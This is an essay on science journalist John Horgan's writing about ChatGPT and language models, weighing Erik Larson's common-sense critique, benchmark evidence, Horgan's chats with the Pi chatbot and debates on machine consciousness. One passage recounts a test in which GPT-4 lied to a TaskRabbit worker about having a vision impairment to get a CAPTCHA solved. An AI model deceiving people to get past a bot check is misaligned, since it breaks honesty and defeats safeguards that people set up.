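# John Horgan on ChatGPT and large language models

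## Horgan's views on artificial intelligence before ChatGPT

John Horgan (born 1953) is an American science journalist. His best-known book, *The End of Science* (1996), argues that the great age of scientific discovery is over. He has spent much of his career attacking scientists' larger claims, often those about artificial intelligence (AI). He had doubted for many years that machines would ever match human minds when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed requests in fluent prose, in November 2022. He wrote several columns about it in 2023.

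Horgan's biography on his website Mind-Body Problems lists degrees in English and journalism but no scientific training. His first writing job, from 1983 to 1986, was at IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for electrical engineers. He then worked as a staff writer at Scientific American until 1997, when the magazine fired him in a dispute over *The End of Science*. He later returned as a freelancer, and wrote a blog called Cross-Check for its website from 2010 to 2020 and guest columns until 2022. In January 2023 he started his own free journal under the same name. In *About Cross-Check*, he says he makes his living "whacking experts" and admits that he has no expertise in anything himself.

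### The end-of-science thesis

The book's title has misled many people. After a year of arguments about it, Horgan explained what he had meant in *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997). He argues that scientists have already mapped reality, from quarks to galaxies, and traced its history from the big bang through natural selection to us. He thinks this map is essentially true, so nobody will overturn it, and so complete that mostly details remain. Further research may bring "no more great revelations or revolutions but only incremental returns". He considers past success the main obstacle, though budgets and the limits of the human brain matter too. In his view, some deep questions will never be answered, such as why there is something rather than nothing. Scientists who refuse to settle for details drift into what he calls ironic science, speculation like string theory that no experiment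 can check.

Horgan conceded that the book had never defined "fundamental", and proposed that a theory is more fundamental the more widely it applies in space and time. By this definition, quantum mechanics and general relativity are the most fundamental theories. In his view, even the discovery of the double helix only showed how heredity works at the molecular level and did not overturn Darwin's framework.

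All this concerns pure science, the attempt to understand nature for its own sake. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), in a hostile review, quoted the book as saying "not applied science, but science at its purest and grandest". In the second half of his 1997 piece, *A Talk by John Horgan*, he granted that applied science has much further to go and that nobody can say where it will stop. He thought he could see some limits coming, and cited fusion power, immortality and a cure for cancer, but not AI. In the preface to the 2015 edition, which he excerpted in *Was I Wrong about "The End of Science"?*, he expected our descendants to invent "gadgets even cooler than smart phones". He made the same distinction between pure and applied science in a podcast interview, Flux's *Science was always threatened by human limits* (2026).

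A better machine does not by itself refute Horgan's thesis, and his remarks indicate that he would class it as engineering. Writing in 1997 about computer models of the weather, he said that people have drifted from science into engineering once they ask only whether a model works and no longer whether it is true. A discovery on the scale of natural selection or quantum mechanics would count against his thesis, as would a real answer to one of the questions he calls unanswerable. It is less clear whether the thesis covers mathematics. At a New York panel in November 1996, he asked the speakers whether science was infinite, "like literature or even mathematics", or had an end point. That suggests he never meant to include mathematics, in which case a machine that proves theorems would not count against the thesis.

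Horgan had considered the possibility that a machine might make the discovery before the book came out. In 1993 he spent a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, and in 2026 he reposted his account as *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*. Minsky predicted that humans would soon build machines that surpass them as scientists. When Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky called him a racist. Horgan's objection is weak, because a deeper theory would be no less deep if a machine found it, and if the map of reality is nearly complete, machines should have little left to discover too.

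In the last chapter of *The End of Science*, Horgan imagined a godlike computer in the far future that tries to explain its own existence. It fails because the riddle has no answer, he recalled in his column *My Doubts about The End of Science* (Horgan, 2023). He thought, then, that no amount of machine intelligence would help with the deepest questions.

### From believer to doubter

Horgan was at first a believer in AI. In 1984 he edited an article for an IEEE Spectrum special issue on how AI would transform the world. In it, the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth forecast that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. Funding then dried up in a slump known as an "AI winter". In 1998 Horgan asked Hayes-Roth how his predictions had held up. Hayes-Roth laughed and replied, "You've got a mean streak." He then explained that a program that does one specialised job, such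 as playing chess, does not adapt easily to another, so engineers have to start again each time.

Horgan expressed doubts about artificial intelligence in a December 2020 column for Scientific American, *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, drawing mostly on other people's findings. A Google Health team had reported in *Nature* that its program beat humans at diagnosing breast cancer, but a group led by the genomics researcher Benjamin Haibe-Kains replied that the report had little scientific value without the code and a full account of the methods. One review had found that only 15 percent of AI studies shared their code. The technology analyst Jeffrey Funk had examined 40 AI start-ups and judged many of them much less valuable to society than the hype implied. The journal *Science* had reported stalled progress in some areas, including information retrieval. Yoshua Bengio,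 a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), complained that machines still learned narrowly and made stupid mistakes. Gary Marcus, an entrepreneur and critic of the field, warned that a new AI winter might come once investors saw how much the field's leaders had oversold AI.

These were fair complaints about AI in 2020, but they don't bear on what machines can do in the long run. Horgan had a separate, much shorter argument about that. He wrote that he had become a doubter as he realised that the mind remains as mysterious as ever despite all the advances of neuroscience and AI. He concluded that machines will never equal our intelligence: "They will always remain mere machines. That's my guess, and my hope." He was unusually candid in stating his hope alongside his guess. But his argument needs the premise that engineers must understand a mind before they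 can match its intelligence, and he did not defend that premise.

In the same column, Horgan mentioned GPT-3, the OpenAI language model from which ChatGPT descends, but only as something that had frightened a *New York Times* columnist. He did not discuss what it could do.

He also quoted Erik Larson, an AI entrepreneur whose book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* came out in April 2021. The myth is the belief that AI will inevitably reach and surpass human intelligence. Larson holds that "success with narrow applications gets us not one step closer to general intelligence". In chapter 18, he calls the use of deep learning to play games a dead end for achieving general intelligence and accuses the field of profiting from easy problems. Much of the book is about abduction, which means inferring the most plausible cause of something observed. Larson argues that machine learning relies on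 induction, the projection of past patterns onto new cases, and that nobody knows how to program abduction.

Horgan endorsed Larson's book, according to Mind Matters' *Why Did a Prominent Science Writer Come To Doubt the AI Takeover?*, though Larson writes for that outlet. Larson says that we have no grounds for thinking general AI must come, but he does not call it impossible, as a Mind Matters (2021) discussion of the book stresses. Horgan's "never" is a much stronger claim, and Larson's arguments do not establish it.

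### The singularity

Horgan was harsher about the singularity, the predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. In a 2010 column, *Singularity Schtick*, he called the movement around the inventor Ray Kurzweil a cult. He had made the full case two years earlier in "The Consciousness Conundrum", an article for his old employer IEEE Spectrum. The blog Integral Options (2008) reposted its opening. At 62 he revised the article for Scientific American as *The Singularity and the Neural Code*.

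Horgan began with a calculation used by enthusiasts. If a brain has a quadrillion synapses (connections between nerve cells), each handling about ten electrical pulses, or spikes, a second, and each spike counts as one computer operation, then the brain performs 10 quadrillion operations a second. Horgan accepted in 2008 that supercomputers would pass that figure within a decade, and in the revision he noted that some already had. He objected that the calculation leaves out the software. Nobody knows the neural code, the rules by which spikes become perceptions and memories. If only the rate of firing matters, the sequences 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing, since each has three spikes; if timing matters too, they can mean different things. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told him that brains may also process information through genes and hormones, which the calculation leaves out. Rose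 added that interpreting one man's response to a passing red bus would require knowing his whole life history, including that a bus nearly ran him over as a child.

This is a good argument against uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, because nobody can copy the neural code without being able to read it. It is much weaker against a machine that becomes intelligent by some other route. In the 2008 text, Horgan reported Minsky's admission that computers could not even tell cats from dogs unless someone painstakingly programmed them to. The revision omits that passage. By the time it appeared, neural networks had learned to tell them apart from labelled photographs, even though the neural code was as obscure as before.

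Horgan ends both versions by calling the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision", an escapist fantasy that distracts engineers from war, poverty and climate change. He repeated this criticism in a 2016 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky why the criticism was wrong. Yudkowsky answered, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people."

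Yudkowsky then said that the forecast depends on how large each improvement is, relative to the one before, once an AI is good enough to improve its own design. If this ratio, *k*, stays above 1 for long enough, the gains grow into superintelligence. If *k* is below 1, the gains shrink, and at *k* = 0.5 all the later ones together add up to no more than the first. Which case holds depends on algorithms, not on whether some people are escapists.

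Yudkowsky was right on that point, and Horgan did not reply to it in the interview. Yudkowsky's positive case is weaker. He observed that chess programs kept improving past the human level, and that human brains are not vastly bigger than chimpanzees'. That is decent evidence that human intelligence is not a ceiling, but it does not establish runaway self-improvement. Horgan also asked whether anyone could create superintelligence without knowing how brains work. Yudkowsky replied that they could only in the sense that people can build airplanes without knowing how a bird flies, which in effect addressed the neural code.

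### Language models and the Turing test

The systems behind ChatGPT draw very little on the neural code. A large language model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that use adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which start out random. Engineers run the network over an enormous body of text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. Further training on sample answers and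 human ratings gets the network to respond to requests rather than merely continue text.

To write a reply, the network takes in the user's words and computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the reply is complete. Training leaves only the weights, and the network computes each reply from them rather than looking it up in a database. It can reproduce some passages word for word, typically ones that occurred many times in the training text, but it generates those token by token as well. Some products add a web search and put the results into the input. This process does not settle whether such a system understands anything, but it does mean that objections to programs with canned replies do not automatically apply.

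The best-known test for a conversing machine dates from 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine would play well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Because the test measures only behaviour, someone who cares about what goes on inside the machine, as Horgan does, can accept that a program has passed and still deny that it thinks.

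### Forecasts and doubts on record in 2022

Optimists and skeptics about AI had both published their views before ChatGPT appeared. Horgan reported in 2008 that Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist, had predicted the singularity would arrive no later than 2030. Marcus's warning of another AI winter was conditional and gave no date. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, published in Scientific American in June 2022, made the more modest complaint that engineering practice was far ahead of scientific understanding, and said researchers should look beyond their flashy demonstrations.

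ChatGPT most directly challenged the claim, made by Hayes-Roth in 1998 and sharpened by Larson in 2021, that skill at one task does not carry over to others. That claim is at least harder to defend when a single network can draft letters, translate and write computer code. Horgan's own forecast that machines would "never" equal us is harder to test, because it has no end date and he did not say what a machine would have to do to equal us. Evidence can count against him if he meant performance, but if he meant having a mind, it is unclear whether any performance could. Horgan (2026) later wrote in *Epstein and The End of "Pure" Science*, "I admit I didn't see ChatGPT and other new AIs coming."

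## The October 2023 column on why ChatGPT lacks common sense

On 4 October 2023, at Horgan's invitation, Erik Larson spoke about ChatGPT at Stevens Institute of Technology, Horgan's university. Nine days later Horgan published a summary of the talk, *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype* (2023). Nearly all its technical claims are Larson's, either quoted or paraphrased. In his opening, Horgan mocks both the people who expect AI to destroy us and those who expect it to save us, and offers "a no-bullshit take" instead.

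Horgan also vouches for Larson, who founded two AI companies with support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and in the early 2000s worked at Cycorp, one of the first firms that tried to give computers general, common-sense knowledge. Larson is qualified, but Horgan had already endorsed his book, so he knew what kind of talk to expect. Horgan quotes nobody who thinks that language models do understand things, and he raises no objections himself. Two days later, in *Can a Chatbot Be Aware That It's Not Aware?* (2023), he called the column "a critical look" and mentioned having said that ChatGPT "couldn't possibly be as smart as enthusiasts claim". He seems to have shared Larson's general verdict, though not necessarily every step of the argument.

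### Larson's argument

Larson began by conceding that ChatGPT had taken him by surprise and that nobody could have built a program that converses so well even a decade earlier. He thought it could easily pass the Turing test unless the judge knew how to trip it up. It had also overcome language obstacles sooner than he had expected in his 2021 book, though Horgan does not list them.

The case against ChatGPT starts with abduction, which means inferring the most probable cause of an observation. Someone who sees a wet street may infer that it has been raining, but a water tanker may have spilled its load, children may have been playing with water guns, or a car may have run over a fire hydrant. Larson holds that choosing among these explanations takes common sense. You have to know what water is, where it comes from and how it behaves, which he calls having "a model of how the world works".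 He had assumed that engineers would need to program this knowledge into a machine piece by piece.

ChatGPT's designers relied instead on induction from masses of text. Larson argues that no amount of data and computing power could stand in for knowledge of the world. Without a world model, ChatGPT has nothing to check a strange answer against, so some of its answers are ridiculous. If a user then asks for an explanation, it confabulates, producing one that is fluent but invented. (Larson adds that it "literally lies to you", which cannot be right on his own account, since a liar has to know the truth.) Nobody can tell beforehand which questions will cause trouble, and he considers this flaw "fatal" for any crucial task. Patches will not fix it, just as plugging holes will not fix a badly built boat. Larson therefore thinks ChatGPT is probably a dead end for building a superintelligence with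 common sense.

Horgan's argument looks stronger than it is because he misdescribes how ChatGPT works. He writes that it composes its reply from human responses to similar sequences "in its enormous database". A program that looked up old replies would obviously have no model of the world. But ChatGPT has no such database, only its trained weights, and it is much less obvious what those can contain.

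### Whether text prediction rules out a world model

Larson's argument depends on the premise that a network trained by induction can pick up only surface patterns, which he does not defend in the column. Training rewards good guesses at the next word, however the network arrives at them. If keeping track of how water behaves improves the guesses, training will tend to favour weights that keep track of it.

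The wet street example suggests that the gap between induction and abduction may be small. Suppose that rain wets the street on one day in five and a spilling tanker does so on one day in a thousand. Rain is then 200 times more likely. Now suppose that the next street is dry, and that rain here misses the next street only once in a thousand times. The probability of rain here and a dry street there is 1 in 5,000, while the probability of the tanker, which would leave the next street dry anyway, stays at 1 in 1,000. The tanker is now five times more likely. This is abduction by the column's definition, and experience could supply every number in it. Larson could reply that somebody first has to think of the tanker, and that counting can't do that. That is a good reply when the right explanation is something nobody has thought of, but people often mention tankers and hydrants on the internet.

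There is also direct evidence that the premise is false as a general rule. In 2022 Kenneth Li, a graduate student at Harvard, and his colleagues trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they changed that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match.

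An Othello board has only 64 squares, and a network can predict well without a good model of what it predicts. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

Shortly before Horgan wrote, researchers were evenly divided on whether language models could understand language. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, cite a 2022 survey in which 51 percent of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Mitchell and Krakauer also warn against judging understanding by test scores. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance at deciding which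 of two statements fitted an argument. One research group then noticed that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When the group altered the test to remove those clues, BERT did little better than random guessing.

Melanie Mitchell returned to the subject in 2026 in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, and still doubts that these systems understand the world as people do. She describes a test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190, yet all the models did substantially worse on problems of this sort. Mitchell concludes that whatever world models the systems may have, they "are not like ours". She also quotes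 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text is "learning a world model" and in late 2025 that such models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Both statements can be true, because a network can learn a world model that is missing a lot.

The strongest evidence against Larson is how newer systems perform in unfamiliar environments. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 model, reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests systems in interactive environments they have not met before. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says in the announcement that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. It is hard to see how a system could do that without working out how each environment responds, and that is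 a world model in Larson's sense, though only a local one. However, the software company MindStudio points out that OpenAI tested Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models on the same chart ran under less favourable conditions. MindStudio adds that the ARC Prize team does not take a full score as proof of general intelligence.

Astra's success is strong evidence against Larson's starting assumption that somebody has to program in the general knowledge. It does not show what text prediction alone can achieve, because Astra's training also included reinforcement learning, in which a system receives rewards for good results.

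### Invented causes

Larson's most specific evidence concerned cause and effect. He described a woman who, minutes after her employer suspended her and had her escorted out, came back with a gun, killed two people and critically injured a third. ChatGPT correctly infers that the suspension led to the shooting, he said, but it also tends to invent causal connections between unrelated events. Horgan gives no source for this, but it is very probably *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* by Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023), which contains the sentence about the shooting almost word for word and uses the same technical name for the task, event causality identification.

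Gao and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a sentence at a time and asked whether one event in it had caused another. On one dataset GPT-4, the newest of the four, was right about 94.7 percent of the pairs with a causal link but only 41.4 percent of the pairs without one. On a related test with simpler pairs of events, each newer model was worse than the last at rejecting false links, and accuracy on those pairs fell from 95.2 percent for the oldest to 57.5 percent for GPT-4. The researchers suspect that the training text is partly to blame, because people often write about causes but seldom say that two events are unrelated. They suspect that the later training on human ratings also contributed.

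Larson reported this finding accurately, but it supports his larger argument much less than he thought. After some extra training for the task, BERT got 83.6 percent of the unconnected pairs right and was far more accurate than GPT-4 overall. Nobody programmed common sense into BERT. As Gao and colleagues explain, it had learned that most pairs in this dataset have no causal link. If a small inductive network can score well that way, GPT-4's low score is poor evidence that it lacks a world model.

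Accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt. Including two causal and four non-causal examples cut one model's accuracy on unconnected pairs from 67.7 to 18.2 percent, while including four causal and 48 non-causal examples raised it to 77 percent. These swings look more like an unstable threshold for answering yes than a lack of knowledge about how the world works, but they are still a serious defect in a tool that people might consult about causes.

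The same researchers ran another test that is much closer to the wet street example. In one question, a man falls unconscious, and the model must choose whether this happened because an assailant struck him on the head or because an assailant took his wallet. GPT-4 correctly answered 98.1 percent of the questions in a set about everyday life and 84.5 percent in a set that required more specialised knowledge. Gao and colleagues consider the format too easy, since a model only has to compare two options. Yet Larson had said that a machine needs a world model to compare possible causes and choose the most plausible. Human judges also accepted 85 percent of GPT-4's explanations of real causal links, compared with 89.5 percent of those written by people.

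All these figures are for models available in March and April 2023, so they don't show how often a 2026 model invents a cause.

### The practical claims in 2026

Larson told his audience that ChatGPT had no information from after January 2022 and was "of almost zero value" for reasoning about current events. This was already out of date, because Microsoft had connected ChatGPT to its Bing search engine in September. Larson told Horgan this after the talk, according to Horgan's postscript, but thought the connection added little more than summaries of web pages. He was right that a search leaves the model unchanged, but people who follow the news are also summarising what they read. OpenAI now advertises that Astra can conduct online research, install and test software and update a company's customer records, so the age of the training text matters much less than it did.

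Larson also argued that updating ChatGPT or fixing a flaw in it was ruinously expensive. He said a retraining run took 3,125 servers more than three months and cost an estimated couple of billion dollars. These numbers are inconsistent. If each server holds eight chips, running all 25,000 chips continuously for 90 days comes to 25,000 × 24 × 90 = 54 million chip-hours. At $2 billion, each chip-hour would cost about $37. In 2023 cloud companies typically rented out suitable chips for a few dollars an hour. At $4 an hour, the run would cost $216 million, roughly a ninth of Larson's figure. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that, but he was talking about a single run.

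Horgan was still right that only very rich organisations can pay for such a run. But a developer doesn't have to start from scratch to fix a flaw. Gao and colleagues note that OpenAI made two of the models they tested by training an earlier one further.

Larson suspected that ChatGPT's defects explained why it was "not causing a major splash in the business world". But Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023) had reported that June, after a meeting of 200 chief executives at Yale, that AI was well on its way into every part of large companies' operations. They were writing about their own event, however, and chief executives like to appear up to date. Larson's description is out of date now, but AI's effect on business remains uneven. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is "nowhere near evenly distributed across the economy". Hong, Burnham and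 Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which AI beats people.

To find out why, Hong and her co-authors at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models some of the group's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026 the two best models scored an average of 65 percent. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its general capabilities index.

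Both sides can cite these results. A program with a "fundamental inability to understand how things work", as Larson put it, should not be able to satisfy about two-thirds of what a research group asks of its staff. But Epoch could not yet hand the work over to any of these models, which fits Larson's warning against entrusting such systems with crucial tasks.

His complaint about unpredictability has held up best. Mitchell repeated it in 2026, writing that AI systems do extremely well "until, often unexpectedly, they don't". Kan and colleagues tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering, which few people would have guessed.

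The dead-end forecast has held up worst. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space reported that the company's co-founder Greg Brockman was saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people at most mental work, had arrived. Brockman had a commercial interest in saying so, but Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, has come close to the same view. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", after giving it tasks that included starting a profitable business and doing original academic research.

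None of this strictly refutes Larson, who was talking about superintelligence and, in Horgan's summary, said "probably". He could also argue that today's systems are no longer the ChatGPT he criticised, because developers have added reinforcement learning, web search and the ability to operate software. But he dismissed such additions as plugging holes in a boat, and the systems have advanced much further than he expected.

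### Misinformation, weapons and moguls

Larson ended with the dangers of AI. He was impatient with stories in which machines become sentient and turn on us, because he thought they distract people from "very real dangers". These include misinformation, such as phony speeches and videos that could disrupt an election, and weapons that navigate and kill without a human operator. Armies want such weapons because using them spares their own soldiers, and he said he knew of a company designing submarines that could continue a mission after losing all contact with humans. He feared that governments would fail to regulate any of this, since institutions always lag behind technology.

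Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), from the same month, describes a debate between hostile factions, some worried about far-future risks and others about the harm that chatbots and deepfake videos were already doing. Larson plainly belongs to the second group, and Horgan's mockery of doomsayers suggests that he does too. But Larson's reason for dismissing the far-future risks is weak. A machine can do enormous damage without being sentient or malicious if it is capable and pursues something its makers did not intend when nobody can stop it. Larson's own submarine is a reasonable example of such a machine.

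Horgan's own complaints in 2023 were more about the people who own the machines. His column *How AI Moguls Are Like Mobsters* compared AI executives to the mobsters in the television series *The Sopranos*. He mentions the column at the end of *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?* (2023), where he imagines a future mathematics that resembles a car factory. Robots do the hard work, a few technicians monitor them, and the owners, already rich and powerful, become more so.

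## Horgan's chatbot conversations and the "ChatGPT-Me" column

Two days after summarising Larson's talk, Horgan published excerpts from his own conversations with Pi, a chatbot that the start-up Inflection AI had designed as a friendly companion. His friend Robert Wright, a journalist who writes about evolution and religion, had urged him to try it, just as Wright had once told him not to dismiss Buddhism without going on a retreat. A month later Horgan wrote a much darker column, in which he wondered whether he was any better than a chatbot.

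### The conversations with Pi

Horgan began by asking Pi for help with a column about technology that would let people control their moods. Pi suggested starting with antidepressants and therapy, then asking whether people needed anything more powerful, which Horgan thought were good ideas. When he asked whether Pi had moods, it answered that it could understand emotions as concepts and mimic them but did not feel them. It added that it learned about people from every conversation.

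Several days later, Horgan asked why quantum mechanics has two mathematical forms, one using vectors and matrices and the other using differential equations. Pi replied that linear algebra describes how quantum systems behave in general, while calculus describes how individual particles or systems behave at a particular time or place. It recommended linear algebra for quantum computing. Horgan told it, "You're better at explaining these things than the human experts I know."

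The explanation did not deserve that praise. Pi was right about quantum computing but missed the connection Horgan had asked about. The matrix and differential equation forms describe the same thing. The state of a quantum system is a vector, and the Schrödinger equation gives its rate of change. For a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, the vector is two complex numbers, *a* and *b*, with |*a*|² + |*b*|² = 1, and each operation multiplies it by a two-by-two matrix. A particle that could be anywhere along a line needs a number for every position, so the vector is a function and the equation becomes a differential equation. Horgan had taken a university course in quantum mechanics in 2020, and he still called the response helpful.

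Two months later Pi greeted Horgan as a stranger, and he had to tell it again that he was a writer. This casts doubt on its earlier remark about learning from him. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so it can use what a person has told it only if the software puts that text back into its input. The company may train a later version on old conversations, but that is not the same as getting to know someone.

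Horgan then raised with Pi the critics' charge that it merely parrots what people write on the internet and has no common sense. Pi replied that it did lack a human's knowledge of the world but was not only parroting, since it could generate new responses. Horgan told Pi it was very nice, "even if you are just an algorithm". In the column he joked that anything so friendly must secretly hate him, like the murderous robots in the television series *Westworld*.

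Horgan's chatbot conversations were pleasant but tested very little. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person chats, and aggressive probing, in which an expert looks for signs that the other party isn't human. Horgan's chats were almost entirely friendly. He had just reported Larson's view that trick questions expose a chatbot's lack of common sense, but the published excerpts contain no such questions.

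### What a chatbot's denial is worth

Horgan was most struck by what he called Pi's awareness of its lack of awareness. Taken literally, the phrase contradicts itself, because being aware of a lack of awareness is already a form of awareness. It makes sense only if "awareness" has two meanings, so that Pi has information about itself but no experience of having it. Even then, the information may be very thin, since a book can contain the true sentence "This book has no feelings" without any understanding of books or feelings.

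Closer to Truth's *If a computer could speak we could not understand it* makes a similar distinction in discussing Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person. Lemoine thought that LaMDA could not only correctly call itself a chatbot but was also aware of its own inner states, and that there was something it was like to be LaMDA. Pi's remarks about itself are evidence only that it can correctly call itself a chatbot.

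The denial does not prove that Pi lacks feelings either. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom (Roughly) Daily quotes, points out that AIs mimic human text by default, and humans almost always describe themselves as conscious. Further training can make an AI say instead that it is just a computer program. A developer could probably get either answer from much the same network, so neither is good evidence of what is happening inside it.

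A self-report would be better evidence if it changed when the inner state changed. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this by inserting a concept into Claude models' internal activity and asking whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. This suggests a limited and unreliable ability to report on internal states, which Horgan's chat could not have revealed. It doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

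### Wright's case for machine empathy

Wright was impressed instead by what he saw as ChatGPT's cognitive empathy, the ability to work out how another person sees a situation, which psychologists often call "theory of mind". He was writing a book on the subject and set out his case in the spring of 2023, in Nonzero's *ChatGPT is capable of cognitive empathy!* His first example was a test in which GPT-4 had to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Wright reasoned that a successful lie requires some model of what the other person believes and would do if they knew the truth.

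He thought that GPT-4 might contain a pattern of information representing the worker's beliefs, and that it at least behaved as if it did. He did not think that it had the experience people have when they imagine another mind, but he wrote that "it's the behavior that matters" for judging the effects of AI.

Wright also cited the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had given OpenAI's models false-belief tests. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the model must predict what someone who can't see inside will expect to find. The 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40 percent of such tasks, roughly the level of a three-and-a-half-year-old. GPT-3.5 solved 90 percent and GPT-4 95 percent. Nobody had designed the models to have this skill. Wright suggested that in training machines to imitate human language, engineers were reverse-engineering the human mind without trying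 to.

These scores were less reliable than they looked. In February 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, and GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would believe the label. Kosinski later used a stricter test, in which a model also had to answer correctly when the person knew the truth. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, so by mid-2023 the ability was real but inconsistent.

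Wright's favourite example came from his own conversation with GPT-4. He described a teacher humiliating a student in class and asked what another student, who is attracted to the humiliated student's girlfriend, might feel. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he recalled being shocked by the answer, which the magazine describes as a single word, "schadenfreude". In the transcript, however, schadenfreude is the first of five possibilities, and the others are opportunism, sympathy, indifference and anxiety. A list that broad could hardly be wrong, but GPT-4 put the best answer first and gave a sensible reason for it, that the girlfriend might reconsider the relationship. That is hard to explain without crediting the model with some grasp of jealousy.

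Wright and Horgan disagreed less than it seems. Wright made a claim about GPT-4's behaviour and the information behind it, and set aside whether it felt anything. Horgan's reply, that nobody can be sure whether a machine is sentient, doesn't contradict that claim. They did disagree about how capable the machines were. Wright had better evidence on this point, though he was too quick in his article to equate a test score with an ability.

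### The solipsism problem

Horgan had explained his doubts about sentience six months earlier in *The Solipsism Problem* (Horgan, 2023). He calls solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being in existence, absurd but irrefutable, because each of us has direct access to only one mind and has to infer the others from what people say and do. Scientists lack what the neuroscientist Christof Koch calls a consciousness meter, a device that would measure consciousness as a thermometer measures temperature. Horgan therefore can't be certain that his reader is conscious, "let alone a jellyfish, bot or doorknob".

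Philosophers usually call this the problem of other minds. In *Understanding Understanding*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objects to Horgan's name for it because solipsism is doubt about the whole outside world, not just about other people's minds. The correction is fair but does not affect the argument.

Horgan's argument also implies that no one can verify that a chatbot isn't conscious. He mostly accepts this. Horgan (2026), in *Okay, AI Is Cool. But I Still Loathe It*, calls the debate over whether AIs are conscious "irresolvable" for the same reason. But in November 2023 he called ChatGPT "mindless", and if that means "without consciousness", his own argument implies that he couldn't have known it.

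"Irresolvable" is also too strong, because scientists weigh evidence even though they are rarely certain. Horgan has good grounds for thinking that his friends are conscious, since they have brains like his, evolved as he did and cry out when hurt. A chatbot has no such brain or history, and its talk about feelings counts for less because its makers trained it on human talk about feelings. This makes Pi a much worse candidate for consciousness than Wright, though how much worse depends on which theory of consciousness is right.

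### Free Will and ChatGPT-Me

In November 2023 Horgan defended free will against the neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky, whose book *Determined* argues that it does not exist. *Free Will and the Sapolsky Paradox* (Horgan, 2023) defines free will as the capacity to see different possible paths, weigh their pros and cons, and choose one because of that deliberation. Sapolsky had weighed the arguments before rejecting free will, so Horgan took the book as proof that Sapolsky has it. He argued that anyone who agrees with Sapolsky after reading him carefully has it too.

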